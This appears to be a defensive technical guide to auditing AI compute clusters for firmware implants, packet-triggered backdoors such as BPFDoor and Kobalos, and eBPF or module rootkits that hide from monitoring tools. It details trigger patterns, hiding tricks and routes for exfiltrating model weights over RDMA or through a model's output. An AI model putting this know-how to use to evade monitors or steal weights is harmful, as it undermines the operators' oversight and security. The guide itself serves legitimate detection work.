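# Auditing AI compute clusters for hidden network access and firmware backdoors

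## What an AI cluster contains and what an auditor looks for

An AI compute cluster is a set of servers, joined by fast networks, on which an organisation trains AI models or runs trained models for users. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic, and a typical server holds eight of them. It also has two ordinary processors running Linux and many smaller computers that most users never log in to, including management controllers, network cards, switch chips and drives. Each of these smaller computers runs firmware, which is software that runs outside the host operating system and is either stored on the device's own chip or loaded into it at startup.

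An auditor checking a cluster for hidden access looks for implants and undeclared network paths. An implant is unauthorised code or configuration placed in a system to keep access to it or change its behaviour. A dormant implant does nothing visible until it receives a trigger, often a single network packet with a secret pattern, known as a trigger packet or magic packet. Security teams usually find intruders by watching for odd behaviour, so they can miss a dormant implant. The auditor therefore has to list the places where code can sit and then examine them.

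### The parts of one server

The DGX B300, an eight-GPU server from the chip maker NVIDIA, shows how long that list gets. Its main parts are these:

| Part | Number | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Host processors (Intel Xeon) | 2 | Run Linux and start the jobs |
| GPUs | 8 | Do the model's arithmetic and hold its weights, in 288 GB of memory each |
| NVSwitch chips | 2 | Join the eight GPUs to one another |
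| ConnectX-8 network cards | 8 | Join the GPUs to those in other servers |
| BlueField-3 data processing units (DPUs) | 2 | Carry storage and management traffic; each is a network card with its own processors and operating system |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | 1 | Powers, boots, updates and watches the server, whether or not Linux is running |

A flash chip on the board holds the BIOS, the first code the host processors run. The GPU tray has its own management controller, and so does each BlueField card, which makes four in one server.

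NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists firmware versions for 21 kinds of component, 15 on the motherboard tray and 6 on the GPU tray. They include power supplies, drives, PCIe switches and several small logic chips, as well as the parts in the table. At least five companies besides NVIDIA make the hardware: Intel, Broadcom, Micron, Delta and the maker of the boot drives. The eight GPUs count as one kind, so a real machine has more than 21 components. The sample inventory for a single DGX B300 in NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* has 70 entries. At that rate, a cluster of 576 servers, the full size of NVIDIA's reference design, would have 40,320 entries, not counting network switches.

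Even 70 is too low, because the sample inventory leaves out the ten drives, the Intel network card and the TPM (a chip that stores keys and measurements), although the update guide lists firmware for all of them. For the older DGX B200, NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* has no row for the ConnectX or BlueField cards, so an auditor has to take their versions from a separate list, NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026). The correct firmware version also changes between releases. That list, exported in July 2026, gives 40.47.2556 for the ConnectX-8 card in a B300, while the 26.08.1 guide gives 40.48.1132.

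NVIDIA wrote these tools for administrators who want to know what to update. In the sample inventory, one PCIe switch runs version 1.0.8 and the package contains 0.0.8, but the tool marks the switch as up to date. One GPU gets a "No" even though it runs the same version as its seven neighbours. An auditor needs to investigate both results, even if an administrator can ignore them. Checking version numbers is also not enough to detect tampering, because altered firmware can carry the same version number as the original.

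Larger systems, such as the GB200 rack, move some of these parts out of the server. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Previous Releases* lists separate firmware for the power shelves and for the switch trays, each of which has its own BMC, BIOS, logic chips and operating system. An audit that covers only the servers misses this firmware.

According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, administrators can change firmware either over the network through the BMC or from the host's command line. An intruder with access to either route can at least attempt a write, and whether it succeeds depends on the checks in each component. The guide also states that new firmware for the logic chips and the chips that guard the boot process becomes active only after someone cuts the mains power to the whole server. Until then, the stored code and the running code can differ, so an auditor can't infer one from the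 other.

### Four networks

Vendors generally describe four networks in a cluster, though not always the same four. AMD's *Instinct MI300 Series Cluster Reference Guide* lists front-end, accelerator, back-end and out-of-band management networks. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, which covers its DGX SuperPOD reference design, lists compute, storage, in-band management and out-of-band management networks, and leaves out the links between GPUs inside a server. For an audit, it is more useful to group the networks by what each one connects.

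The front-end network connects the servers to users, storage and the outside. Cisco notes that operators can merge it with the storage network. In NVIDIA's design, the in-band network serves as the front-end network, with uplinks to a software registry, code repositories and data sources beyond the cluster. Most legitimate egress (traffic leaving the cluster) goes through the front-end network.

The back-end fabric connects GPUs across servers, usually over InfiniBand or over Ethernet with remote direct memory access. A DGX B300 has eight 800 Gb/s ports for this fabric. Nothing on it normally needs to reach outside the cluster.

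NVLink connects GPUs within a server or rack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes training a large model on NVIDIA racks, reports a bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s per GPU among 72 GPUs.

The management network reaches the BMCs, the switches and the power equipment. In the SuperPOD design, it is separated logically rather than physically. The management switches feed into a shared Ethernet core, and switch configuration keeps the traffic separate. The design also announces routes for the management network to the customer's own network. NVIDIA's *Networking Logical Architecture*, which describes a smaller design, also links the management switches to the core. Some clusters may have the physically separate management network that people often describe, but in these designs, switch settings and firewall rules determine whether a machine in an office can reach a BMC, so an implant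 can consist of one changed setting. NVIDIA's management network also carries the traffic that controls the InfiniBand fabric, so access to it is valuable to an attacker even though its ports run at only 1 Gb/s.

Network cards and GPUs can read and write a server's memory directly, without passing each byte through the processor. This is called direct memory access (DMA). The IOMMU, a hardware unit, limits which memory each device can reach. If an administrator leaves it off or configures it too permissively, a network card with implanted firmware may be able to read or change the Linux kernel's memory.

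Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends the idea to two machines. *OnePiece* (2026), a paper on an inference system, explains that RDMA bypasses the kernel's network code and that, in its "one-sided" form, the sender names an address in the remote machine's memory and the remote processor takes no part in the transfer. With a further feature, GPUDirect RDMA, the network card reads GPU memory directly, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). That memory holds the model's weights. Data can therefore go from a GPU to the network without passing through the part of Linux where firewalls and packet-capture tools normally sit. Operators won't switch RDMA off for an audit because they need its speed. In one production workload at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, it cut average parameter-fetch latency by 35.7% compared with ordinary TCP, according to *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference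 and Training At Scale* (2026).

### What training and inference need from the outside

In the textbook picture, a training cluster takes in data and runs for weeks with no outside communication, while an inference cluster exchanges data with users all day and has little need of a back-end fabric. NVIDIA's guidance partly supports this picture. Its *Network Logical Architecture* recommends the GPU compute fabric for training and calls it optional for pure inference. *Networking Physical Topologies* explains why inference can do without it. Most common pre-trained models fit on a single B300 GPU, and larger ones still fit inside one eight-GPU server.

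This pattern is less consistent at the largest scale. The Beam developers used the same racks, linked by RDMA, for training and for their core inference capacity. ByteDance also runs inference over RDMA, but for recommendation and advertising systems, which are built differently from chatbots.

Training has also come to involve more outside connections. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, and a cluster doing only that could operate under very strict egress rules. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developers train it on the results, then ran for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs and produced more than 100 million attempts. For every GPU that trained, between 3.9 and 5.4 ran inference. The sandboxes (isolated environments in which the model's actions run) covered more than 20 clusters, two clouds and four regions, so some traffic must have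 crossed between sites. An auditor who treats any outside connection from a training job as suspect would get too many false alarms on such a run, and needs a list of declared destinations to compare against.

Inference clusters are difficult to audit because stolen data can leave through the permitted channel. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) lists "front-channel" attacks as one way to steal a model's weights. These attacks hide the weights in the model's ordinary output.

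### Who might place an implant

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as place an implant. Patching the flaw does not remove an implant already placed through it, so a fully patched server can still hold one. Someone with the right password can also place an implant without exploiting a flaw. According to NVIDIA's B200 guide, an update requires the BMC's address, a user name and a password, and the guide's sample commands use "admin" for both the user name and the password.

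Four kinds of attacker could plausibly get into a cluster. A state intruder has time and money and comes in over the network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) calls for protections on AI hardware that withstand attackers up to that level. A supplier, or someone who tampers with the hardware in transit, can plant code before the operator first switches the server on. Where a cloud company rents out whole servers, an earlier tenant with full control of the host can try to write firmware from it, and wiping the disks for the next customer does not remove that firmware. An insider already has the passwords and perhaps a key to the room.

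An attacker's goal affects what an auditor can hope to see. Model weights are the obvious target, since they represent billions of dollars of investment by Ruiloba Portilla's estimate. Stealing them means moving a lot of data. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB. At full speed, copying it out would take 80 seconds over a 100 Gb/s uplink or about two and a quarter hours over a BMC's 1 Gb/s port. A patient thief would send the data more slowly, but all of it would still have to leave the cluster by some route.

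*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) argues that attackers are moving from the usual goals, such as gaining privileges and spreading through a network, towards manipulating an AI system's output, making it slower, less accurate or full of false alarms. Once such a change is in place, nothing has to leave the cluster, so network monitoring alone won't find it. Maintaining lasting access produces the least activity of any goal and may need only one inbound packet a year.

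### The auditor's three questions

To check for unauthorized code, the auditor needs the list of places from the start of this section and a record of what belongs in each. The record should be a cryptographic hash of the approved code, because a version number is weak evidence of what code is present.

An auditor looks for network paths that should not exist. A path can be a cable, a route, a switch setting, a wireless module or an RDMA connection that no firewall inspects. O'Gara and colleagues are interested in connections for a different reason, because knowing which accelerators and network parts took part in a training run helps to verify a developer's claims about that run. One map of the connections would serve both purposes.

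The hardest of the three questions is whether the auditor can believe the component that supplies the answers. NVIDIA's inventory tool, for example, gets its list of firmware versions through the BMC. If the implant is in the BMC, the intruder can put anything in that list, including a correct version number for the BMC itself. Linux has the same weakness, because a kernel implant can alter the information that every program on the machine receives.

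An auditor can reduce this dependence in a few ways. Cross-view comparison obtains the same information by two independent routes and treats any difference as evidence of hiding. An external read copies the contents of memory or a flash chip by a route that the examined software does not control. In attestation, a device sends a signed report of hashes taken before its code ran. Each method still requires the auditor to trust something. For attestation, it is the root of trust, the component on which all later measurements depend. Ruiloba Portilla notes that a root of trust in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware, but also harder to patch. He recommends keeping it small and simple.

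### Publicly known cases

No implant in the kernel, network filters or firmware of an AI cluster appears to have been publicly confirmed. The publicly known attacks on AI developers happened higher in the software stack, in packages and model files. Smith and Ingram describe one from late 2022, in which someone uploaded a malicious package to the public Python index as "torchtriton", the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. Python's installer gave priority to the public copy, and the package sent out user names, environment variables and files from home directories. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which could run code on the machine of anyone who loaded them. Such models were still turning up a year later.

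These cases show that attackers can run code on machines where people build AI, which is a first step towards a deeper implant. They are weaker support for Smith and Ingram's claim about changing goals, because torchtriton was designed to steal ordinary secrets and Smith and Ingram report no effect on any model's output.

Attacks on ordinary servers are better documented. Intruders have used BPFDoor, a Linux backdoor that waits for a trigger packet, and iLOBleed, an implant in the management controllers of HPE servers, against real targets. Researchers have also altered a model's weights in memory in a laboratory, which shows that the attack can work but not whether anyone has tried it on a victim.

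The absence of known cases in AI clusters may not mean that there have been none. A dormant implant is found only if somebody looks for it, and a company that found one in its training cluster would have commercial reasons not to disclose it. The cases involving ordinary servers are also relevant to AI clusters. A DGX B300 runs a version of Ubuntu on Intel processors, and its BMC uses the same standard management protocols as other servers, so an intruder with a working Linux backdoor would probably have little to change.

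## Backdoors that wait for a special packet

BPFDoor is a Linux backdoor that gives an intruder a command shell after a trigger packet reaches the machine. Until then it opens no network port and, in most versions, sends nothing. Security companies link it to Red Menshen, a Chinese espionage group, and many of its known victims are telecommunications companies. Trend Micro, a security company, has examined samples from as early as 2018. The source code leaked in 2022, so other groups can now use it.

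BPFDoor is named after the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF). A program can give the Linux kernel a short list of BPF instructions, which the kernel uses to decide which packets the program receives. Administrators use this feature when they run tcpdump, the standard packet-capture tool. BPFDoor uses the older version, classic BPF, which has only two registers (places to hold a number during a calculation). Its instructions load bytes from the packet, do arithmetic, compare values, jump and return a number. The program gets a copy of the packet unless the filter returns zero, and the original continues through the kernel either way.

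### From installation to shell

Sandfly Security's *BPFDoor* (2022) goes through the leaked code step by step. BPFDoor needs root privileges, so the intruder must already have gained control of the machine some other way. When it starts, it copies itself to /dev/shm, a directory held in memory, runs the copy and deletes the file. Just before the deletion, it changes the file's date to 30 October 2008, probably in case the deletion fails. It creates an empty lock file to prevent a second copy from starting. It also erases its environment variables, which often show who started a process, and takes one of ten names that resemble those of ordinary system services.

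BPFDoor then opens a packet socket, which gives it copies of network packets from the kernel, and attaches a 30-instruction filter. The filter accepts UDP packets and ping requests whose data begins with the two bytes 0x7255, and TCP packets whose data begins with 0x5293. It rejects everything else, so the process uses very little processor time.

When a packet passes the filter, the process checks the password inside it. One password makes the server connect out to an address given in the packet. Another opens a shell on a local port and adds firewall rules that redirect the intruder's connections to that shell. The intruder can then get a root shell by connecting to port 22, while everyone else who connects there still gets the normal login service. If the password is wrong or missing, BPFDoor replies with a single UDP packet containing the character "1".

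The server's own firewall does not prevent any of this. In *BPFDoor*, the pseudonymous researcher haxrob cites the Linux manual's explanation that the kernel passes incoming packets to packet sockets before passing them to its own protocol code. By the time the firewall drops a trigger packet, the filter has already accepted it. A firewall elsewhere on the network can still stop the packet from arriving, but it would have to block ping as well as every port, because BPFDoor accepts trigger packets addressed to any port.

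### The filter is in the kernel, the backdoor is not

Only BPFDoor's packet filter runs in the kernel. A classic BPF filter can return a number, but it cannot check a password, change a firewall rule or start a shell, so an ordinary process does all of that. Many descriptions still call BPFDoor a kernel implant. Rapid7's *BPFdoor in Telecom Networks* (2026), for example, describes it as a backdoor built to operate within the kernel.

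BPFDoor doesn't change the kernel's own code, so the kernel still keeps accurate records of the backdoor's process, executable file and sockets. This makes an auditor's work much easier. BPFDoor can falsify only the details that Linux lets any process set for itself, such as its displayed name. An intruder who adds a kernel rootkit, including one written in eBPF, can falsify the rest.

### Variants since 2022

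In 2023 Trend Micro reported that BPFDoor's filters had become about six times longer, and gave letters to the versions it had found. Rapid7's *New Whitepaper* (2026), based on nearly 300 samples, continued the lettering with seven new variants. These are the ones with a published filter length:

| Variant | Instructions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | The original filter |
| B | 39 | Adds a second TCP pattern, the text "9999" at byte 26 of the data |
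| C | 205 | Much longer filter with the same patterns as B |
| D | 229 | Improved version of C |
| F | 26 | New patterns |
| G | 229, three times | Separate sockets for TCP, UDP and ping |
| I | 11 | Accepts a new pattern on one TCP port |
| J (icmpShell) | 39, then 13 | Carries the shell session inside pings |
| K (httpShell) | 39 or 229 | Takes its trigger from web requests |

The sixfold figure fits a comparison of D with B (5.9 times). Compared with A, the filter in D is 7.6 times as long.

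Variant C's filter checks whether the first half of the packet's first byte is 4, and haxrob's findings suggest that this is a test for IPv4. In samples from a breach at a large telecommunications company in April 2025, haxrob found that BPFDoor had switched to a type of packet socket called SOCK_DGRAM, for which the kernel removes the Ethernet header before the filter runs. The first byte is then the start of the IP header, where a 4 means IPv4. The check had earlier puzzled Trend Micro, because in a full Ethernet frame that byte is part of the destination's hardware address. In that case, the check might have been a mistake or a way to single out certain network cards.

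The change also defeated a common check, in which defenders searched for processes with SOCK_RAW sockets. The new samples use SOCK_DGRAM instead, which looks harmless because programmers associate it with UDP, but the socket still receives TCP packets and pings.

Rapid7's *Hiding in the Tunnels* describes how an attacker can also send the trigger packet inside a tunnel, which wraps one packet in another. The filter rejects the outer packet when it arrives. The kernel then unwraps it and delivers the inner packet on a virtual network interface. BPFDoor watches every interface, so its filter also checks the inner packet and accepts it. Container networks often wrap packets too, so this would probably work on many clusters. However, the filter assumes that every IPv6 header is 40 bytes long, so a trigger packet with any optional IPv6 headers does not activate the implant.

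The httpShell variant works through the proxies in front of many servers. A proxy decrypts web traffic and often adds headers, which shift the position of the data. The attacker pads the request so that "9999" still lands where the filter checks for it. A monitor outside the proxy captures only encrypted traffic.

Rapid7's technical analysis shows that the same packet wakes icmpShell every time. While dormant, the implant uses the 39-instruction filter from variant B, which has fixed patterns. After waking, it attaches a second filter, of 13 instructions, which accepts pings that carry the program's process number in their identifier field. Rapid7 says that the trigger changes every time the program runs because the filter contains this number, but that is true only of the second filter. A firewall rule cannot list the process number in advance, but the session is still fairly easy to recognise.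 Rapid7 found that its pings always have the sequence number 1234, and that the implant sends a keep-alive ping with an invalid code every half second.

Several of the new variants can also forward a trigger to another infected machine. The packet has a field for that machine's address, and the first machine sends the trigger there inside a ping. An attacker could therefore use an infected login node to activate the backdoor on a compute node that has no route from the internet.

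Variant H tries to connect out on its own instead of waiting for a special packet. According to Rapid7, it looks up domain names that resemble those of time servers and tries to connect on port 443. If a connection fails, it tries again after 1 to 2.5 minutes. An auditor has a good chance of finding this variant in the network's DNS lookup records.

In 2025, Trend Micro's *BPFDoor’s Hidden Controller Used Against Asia, Middle East Targets* revealed the program that attackers use to control the backdoor. It was found on a victim's server, and the intruders had used it to reach other infected machines on the same network. The operator can choose TCP, UDP or ping and can enter a different pattern for each copy, so a network rule that looks for the published patterns will miss any copy built with new ones. Passwords can also differ between infections. In 2024, Trend Micro recorded victims among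 telecommunications, finance and retail companies in South Korea, Hong Kong, Myanmar, Malaysia and Egypt.

### Finding a dormant copy on the host

The most useful check is the Linux command `ss -0pb`, which lists packet sockets, the processes that own them and the filters attached to them. Packet sockets hide BPFDoor only from the default output of `ss`. Rapid7 lists them among the backdoor's ways of hiding from `ss`, but its own detection script uses `ss -0pb`.

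On an infected machine that Trend Micro examined, the command returned two processes. One was dhclient, which obtains the machine's network address and had a legitimate filter of 11 instructions. The other ran under the name hald-addon-acpi and had a filter of 30 instructions containing the numbers 29269 and 21139, the decimal forms of 0x7255 and 0x5293.

Searching for those two numbers is a quick first test, but it misses variant F. Filter length is also unreliable, since variant I's filter has 11 instructions, the same as dhclient's, so the auditor has to explain every entry in the list.

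The command also misses raw sockets, which Variant G uses instead of packet sockets, so the auditor has to list those separately. Linux delivers packets to raw sockets after the firewall's input rules have run, so a blocked packet probably would not wake this variant. Linux can also give each container its own network environment, and ss shows only the sockets in the environment where it runs, so the auditor has to repeat the command in each container on the node.

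The next step is to examine the process behind each socket. Sandfly Security's *BPFDoor Detection and Analysis* (2025) compares the original BPFDoor with the newer type that haxrob described:

| What the auditor reads | Original version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Executable file | In /dev/shm, marked as deleted | On disk, like a normal program |
| Displayed name | One of ten, chosen at random | One fixed name per sample, often smartd |
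| Environment variables | Empty | Corrupted by the false name |
| Socket type | SOCK_RAW | SOCK_DGRAM |
| Kernel functions in use | Packet capture | Packet capture |

The changes in the right-hand column removed some of the clearest warning signs. A running program whose file has been deleted from /dev/shm is almost always malicious, and detection tools had started flagging such programs, so the developers stopped deleting the file. They could not remove the packet capture, because BPFDoor needs it to receive a trigger.

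To check whether a process is disguised, the auditor compares its displayed name with the link at `/proc/<PID>/exe`, where PID is the process number. Linux maintains this link itself, and it points to the file the process is running. If a process is displayed as smartd but the link points to a different program, something is wrong. If the link points to the expected path, the auditor still needs to compare the file's hash with the approved one, because an intruder may have replaced the file.

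Newer samples use disguises that suit the machine. Rapid7 found copies posing as Docker, the container software, and as a hardware monitoring service for HPE servers. It also examined a version that stops the real HPE service and takes its place, which avoids resource conflicts that could alert an administrator. GPU servers run many vendor services with obscure names, and a copy made for such a server would presumably use one of those names.

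Lock files are another clue. The original created an empty one at /var/run/haldrund.pid. Newer samples use a path that matches the disguise, such as /var/run/lldpad.lock for a copy posing as lldpad, a network configuration service. An unexplained lock file is worth investigating even if no suspicious process is running, because a crash can leave one behind.

An auditor can also set Linux to record every new packet socket and every new filter. haxrob gives rules for both and warns of false alarms. The rules catch only what happens after the auditor installs them, so a backdoor that had already attached its filter will not show up until it restarts.

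All of these checks should come before any reboot because, according to the security company Elastic, a copy held in temporary storage disappears when the server restarts. The original BPFDoor has no way of restarting itself, so whoever finds it should look for a startup script, a scheduled task or a second copy on disk. Elastic also advises assuming that the intruder's other tools are still on the machine.

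### Why scans and traffic monitoring miss it

A port scan sends packets to each port and records the replies. BPFDoor has no port of its own, and the scanner's packets do not contain the right pattern, so the filter rejects them. The scan shows only the server's normal services.

A dormant copy may produce no traffic for a year, leaving traffic monitors nothing unusual to record. The trigger may then be a single packet addressed to a busy web port. A monitor can catch it only if it covers that part of the network and already has a rule for that pattern. The later shell session gives the monitor more traffic to examine.

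A scan can detect these backdoors if it sends the trigger packet. Sandfly Security suggests sending each server a trigger packet without the correct password and watching for the "1" that BPFDoor sends back. The controller found in 2025 can run the same check, so the operators probably use it to see which of their implants are still running. If a server doesn't reply, that rules out only the trigger patterns the auditor tried. But if the auditor finds one infected machine, they can work out the pattern from its filter and test every other server with it.

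### Working out the trigger from the filter

Working out a pattern means treating the filter as a set of equations. Take this five-instruction filter, with an invented pattern:

| Line | Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `ldh [42]` | Loads the bytes at positions 42 and 43 as one number, A |
| 1 | `add #1000` | Adds 1,000 to A |
| 2 | `jeq #5000, 3, 4` | Goes to line 3 if A is 5,000, otherwise to line 4 |
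| 3 | `ret #65535` | Accepts the packet |
| 4 | `ret #0` | Rejects the packet |

Only one path leads to acceptance, through lines 0, 1, 2 and 3. Call the two unknown bytes x and y. Loaded together, they make the number 256x + y. For the filter to go from line 2 to line 3, the packet must satisfy

256x + y + 1000 = 5000

and so 256x + y = 4000. Each byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, which leaves only one solution: x = 15 and y = 160, or 0F A0 in hexadecimal. The packet must also be at least 44 bytes long, because the kernel rejects a packet if the filter tries to read past its end.

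Positions count from zero at the start of the Ethernet frame. With headers of the usual size (14 bytes for Ethernet, 20 for IPv4 and 8 for UDP), position 42 is the first byte of a UDP packet's data, so the trigger is a UDP packet whose data begins with 0F A0. Real filters usually check the protocol too, but this one doesn't, so it would also accept about one in every 65,536 random packets.

A filter with 229 instructions has many branches and takes a long time to trace by hand. Boesenach's *From bytecode to bytes* presents filterforge, a free tool that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, released in April 2026. The tool searches for the shortest path through the filter that ends in acceptance. It then steps through that path using symbolic execution, which treats each packet byte as an unknown and adds a constraint at each branch. Z3, Microsoft's constraint solver, finds values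 for the bytes, and filterforge assembles them into a packet.

Boesenach demonstrates this on a BPFDoor filter of 16 instructions, which has two accepting paths. The shorter one requires an IPv6 UDP packet with destination port 53, the port for internet name lookups. Boesenach says the tool takes seconds for filters of more than 200 instructions, compared with at least a day by hand. The article has no table of timings, and some analysts already use language models to speed up the manual work, so the time saved in practice may be smaller.

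The filter in the 16-instruction example accepts any UDP packet sent to port 53, including a normal name lookup. Whatever distinguishes the real trigger must therefore be in the process, which filterforge does not analyse. Passwords are also checked there. With a packet that passes the filter, the auditor may still have to reverse-engineer the program to learn what activates the backdoor. Filterforge works only on classic BPF, so it can't analyse an eBPF implant.

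### Kobalos

Intruders installed the Kobalos backdoor on high-performance computing clusters, which are more like AI clusters than the targets in the other cases here. The security company ESET discovered Kobalos and worked with CERN's computer security team on the incidents (ESET, 2021). The first confirmed activity dates from late 2019. *A Wild Kobalos Appears* (M.Léveillé and Sanmillan, 2021) describes one affected machine with at least 512 GB of memory and almost a petabyte of storage.

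Kobalos works without a packet filter. In the most common version, the intruder replaces sshd, the program that handles remote logins, with a copy that contains the backdoor. The copy behaves normally unless a connection comes from TCP source port 55201. The backdoor then takes over and requires the caller to authenticate with a private key and a 32-byte password. A source port is the number on the caller's side of a connection. Computers normally pick it automatically, so few administrators would notice it.

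`ss -0pb` would not reveal this version, because there is no packet socket. The auditor has to compare sshd with the approved file. Checking the version number or the file's date would not help, because the intruders apparently built their copy from the OpenSSH version already on the machine, and they forged the date.

A network scan could still find it. A normal SSH server first sends a line of text identifying its software. Kobalos sends no such line when it takes over, so an outsider without the key or password could connect from the trigger port and compare the response with a normal one. ESET scanned the whole internet for this kind of difference and found tens of victims, including university networks, a large Asian internet provider and a security software company. ESET says a remote check is only "sometimes possible". M.Léveillé and Sanmillan acknowledge that the replaced sshd may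 look like the most common version partly because it was the one their scan could detect. Other versions open their own port or connect out to another infected server.

An auditor can run the same test inside a cluster, but should do it from a machine with a direct route to each server. Routers that translate addresses often change the source port, and the scan would then miss an infected machine.

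On most infected machines, the intruders had also replaced the program that users run to log in to other servers with a version that recorded their passwords. M.Léveillé and Sanmillan think this may explain how Kobalos moved between universities, since researchers often log in to several sites from the same machine. They also report that most computing centres were poorly prepared to investigate, particularly at tracing activity, and nobody established what the intruders wanted.

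### What changes on a GPU node

The host checks work unchanged on a GPU node because the node runs ordinary Linux, but the list of legitimate packet sockets may be longer. Network address services such as dhclient use them, and haxrob reports false positives from systemd, the program that starts and manages Linux services. Any running packet-capture tool will also appear. Clusters that use Ethernet for their back-end fabric may run lldpad or a similar service to exchange settings with the switches. One of the newer BPFDoor samples poses as lldpad, so the name alone doesn't show that a process is legitimate. GPU monitoring tools read temperatures, memory use and error counts, and have no obvious reason to capture packets.

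Most compute nodes in a cluster run the same software, so an auditor can look for backdoors by comparing them. Sandfly Security recommends recording the processes on a machine known to be clean and then looking for differences on similar machines. Here the auditor would record which programs hold packet sockets and what their filters contain. An extra filter on one node out of hundreds stands out even if its pattern has not been seen before. The method fails if the intruder put the implant in the system image that every node starts from, or if the supposedly clean machine is infected.

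The biggest difference is RDMA, whose data bypasses the kernel's network code. That data never reaches a packet socket, so it could not activate an implant like BPFDoor. For the same reason, a clean tcpdump capture on the host does not rule out data leaving over RDMA.

The back-end fabric can still carry a trigger if the operator also uses it for ordinary IP traffic, as InfiniBand allows. That traffic goes through the kernel. The older BPFDoor filters would probably fail on InfiniBand, since they are written for a 14-byte Ethernet header and InfiniBand's is different. The newer ones start from the IP header, so they should work on either network.

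The server also contains Linux systems other than the host. A BlueField DPU runs its own operating system, and many BMCs and network switches run Linux too. Sandfly Security expects BPFDoor to work on such devices if someone compiles it for their processors. Running `ss -0pb` on the host doesn't show these devices' sockets, so the auditor has to log in to each device and run the check there, if the vendor allows it.

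## Kernel rootkits that hide from the tools on the machine

A kernel rootkit is an implant that changes how the operating system's kernel responds to other programs. BPFDoor leaves the kernel's records accurate, so commands such as `ss -0pb` can find it. With a kernel rootkit, the same commands appear to work normally, but their output may leave out the intruder's files, processes and connections.

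Linux has two main ways to add code to a running kernel, and rootkits use both. A kernel module is a file of code that becomes part of the kernel when an administrator loads it. Many device drivers are modules. An eBPF program is smaller. The kernel checks it for safety, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the start or end of a system call (a program's request to the kernel). An intruder needs root privileges to install either kind of rootkit.

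### How an entry disappears

To list a directory, a program such as `ls` makes the system call getdents64. The kernel fills a buffer in the program's memory with one record per file, and each record includes its own length, which the program uses to find the next one. *LinkPro*, a report by the French security company Synacktiv on a rootkit of that name, gives an example with three records of 24, 32 and 24 bytes. To hide the second, the rootkit changes the length in the first record to 24 + 32 = 56. The program then skips from the first record to the third and never reads the second, although it is still in the buffer.

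This trick also hides processes. Linux presents each running process as a directory in /proc, and `ps` builds its list by reading those directories.

Hiding network connections takes more work because Linux has two ways to list them. The older tool, `netstat`, reads text files such as /proc/net/tcp, while `ss` uses a message interface called Netlink. A second rootkit, VoidLink, has a kernel module that removes lines from the text files and an eBPF program that edits the Netlink messages. After the kernel fills the buffer for `ss`, the eBPF program lengthens the message before the hidden one so that `ss` skips the hidden one.

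Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* prints this code. The code checks at most 32 messages in each buffer, and it can't hide the first one because there is no earlier message to lengthen. On a server with many connections, `ss` may therefore still list one that the code is meant to hide. The code also looks for port numbers, which packet sockets don't have, so it would not reliably hide BPFDoor from `ss -0pb`, though a modified version probably could.

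A rootkit can hide its own eBPF programs. The standard tool for listing them, bpftool, repeatedly requests the next program ID until the kernel returns the error "no such entry". The LinkPro rootkit intercepts these requests and returns that error when the next ID is one of its own. *Detection primitives for eBPF rootkits* (Susini and Muir, 2026) tested this on a live kernel and found that the list stopped at the hidden program, so it also omitted every program with a higher ID.

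### LinkPro, VoidLink and Singularity

Two of these three rootkits use ftrace, a Linux facility for tracing kernel functions, to run their own code when a function starts.

| | LinkPro | VoidLink | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | eBPF programs | Kernel module and eBPF program | Kernel module |
| Where it hooks | The getdents, getdents64 and bpf system calls; the network interface | Directory and file reads, socket listings and incoming pings | Many system calls; packet reception |
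| What it hides | Files, processes and its eBPF programs | Files, processes, connections and its module | Files, processes, connections and its module |
| What wakes it | A TCP connection request with a window size of 54321 | A ping with the identifier 0xC0DE, by default | A local signal, number 59 by default, or an environment variable |
| How it became known | Synacktiv investigated a break-in | Check Point found samples | Its developer published it |

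Synacktiv found LinkPro on servers that a victim rented from Amazon's cloud. The intruders entered through a vulnerable Jenkins server, which automates software builds, and then started a malicious container on several Kubernetes clusters, with access to each host's entire disk. LinkPro appeared on several nodes a few weeks later. Synacktiv thinks the intruders wanted money. Many GPU clusters also use Kubernetes to run containers, so a similar intrusion could work on them.

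LinkPro's trigger opens a one-hour window for the sender's address. During that hour, LinkPro redirects the sender's TCP packets from any destination port to its own port, 2233, before the server's firewall processes them, and changes the replies to match. An auditor could compare packet captures from the server and the switch. The server's capture should show traffic arriving at port 2233, while the switch's capture shows the original port, such as 443.

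VoidLink's history is less clear. Check Point Research found a small group of unfamiliar samples in December 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Chinese-Made Malware Framework Targets Linux-Based Cloud Environments* reported no evidence of real infections. Elastic later obtained the developers' source code and scripts. It treats two Alibaba Cloud addresses in the scripts as evidence of use against real targets, but it labels them "Operator IP" in its own list of indicators, so they are weak evidence of a victim. Elastic also cites Check Point's finding that one developer, relying heavily on AI, had a working implant in under a week.

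Singularity is a rootkit that Matheus Alves developed as a research project. Alden knew of no attacks that had used it (*A free and open-source rootkit for Linux*, 2026). The rootkit is unusually thorough. When it hides a process, it also lowers the system's process count, and when it hides a directory, it corrects the number of links that the parent directory reports.

### Listing what is loaded

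The quickest check is to list the kernel's modules with `lsmod`, its eBPF programs with `bpftool prog list` and its ftrace hooks by reading `enabled_functions`. This works only if these lists are complete. The rootkits VoidLink and Singularity remove themselves from the module list and filter what `enabled_functions` shows.

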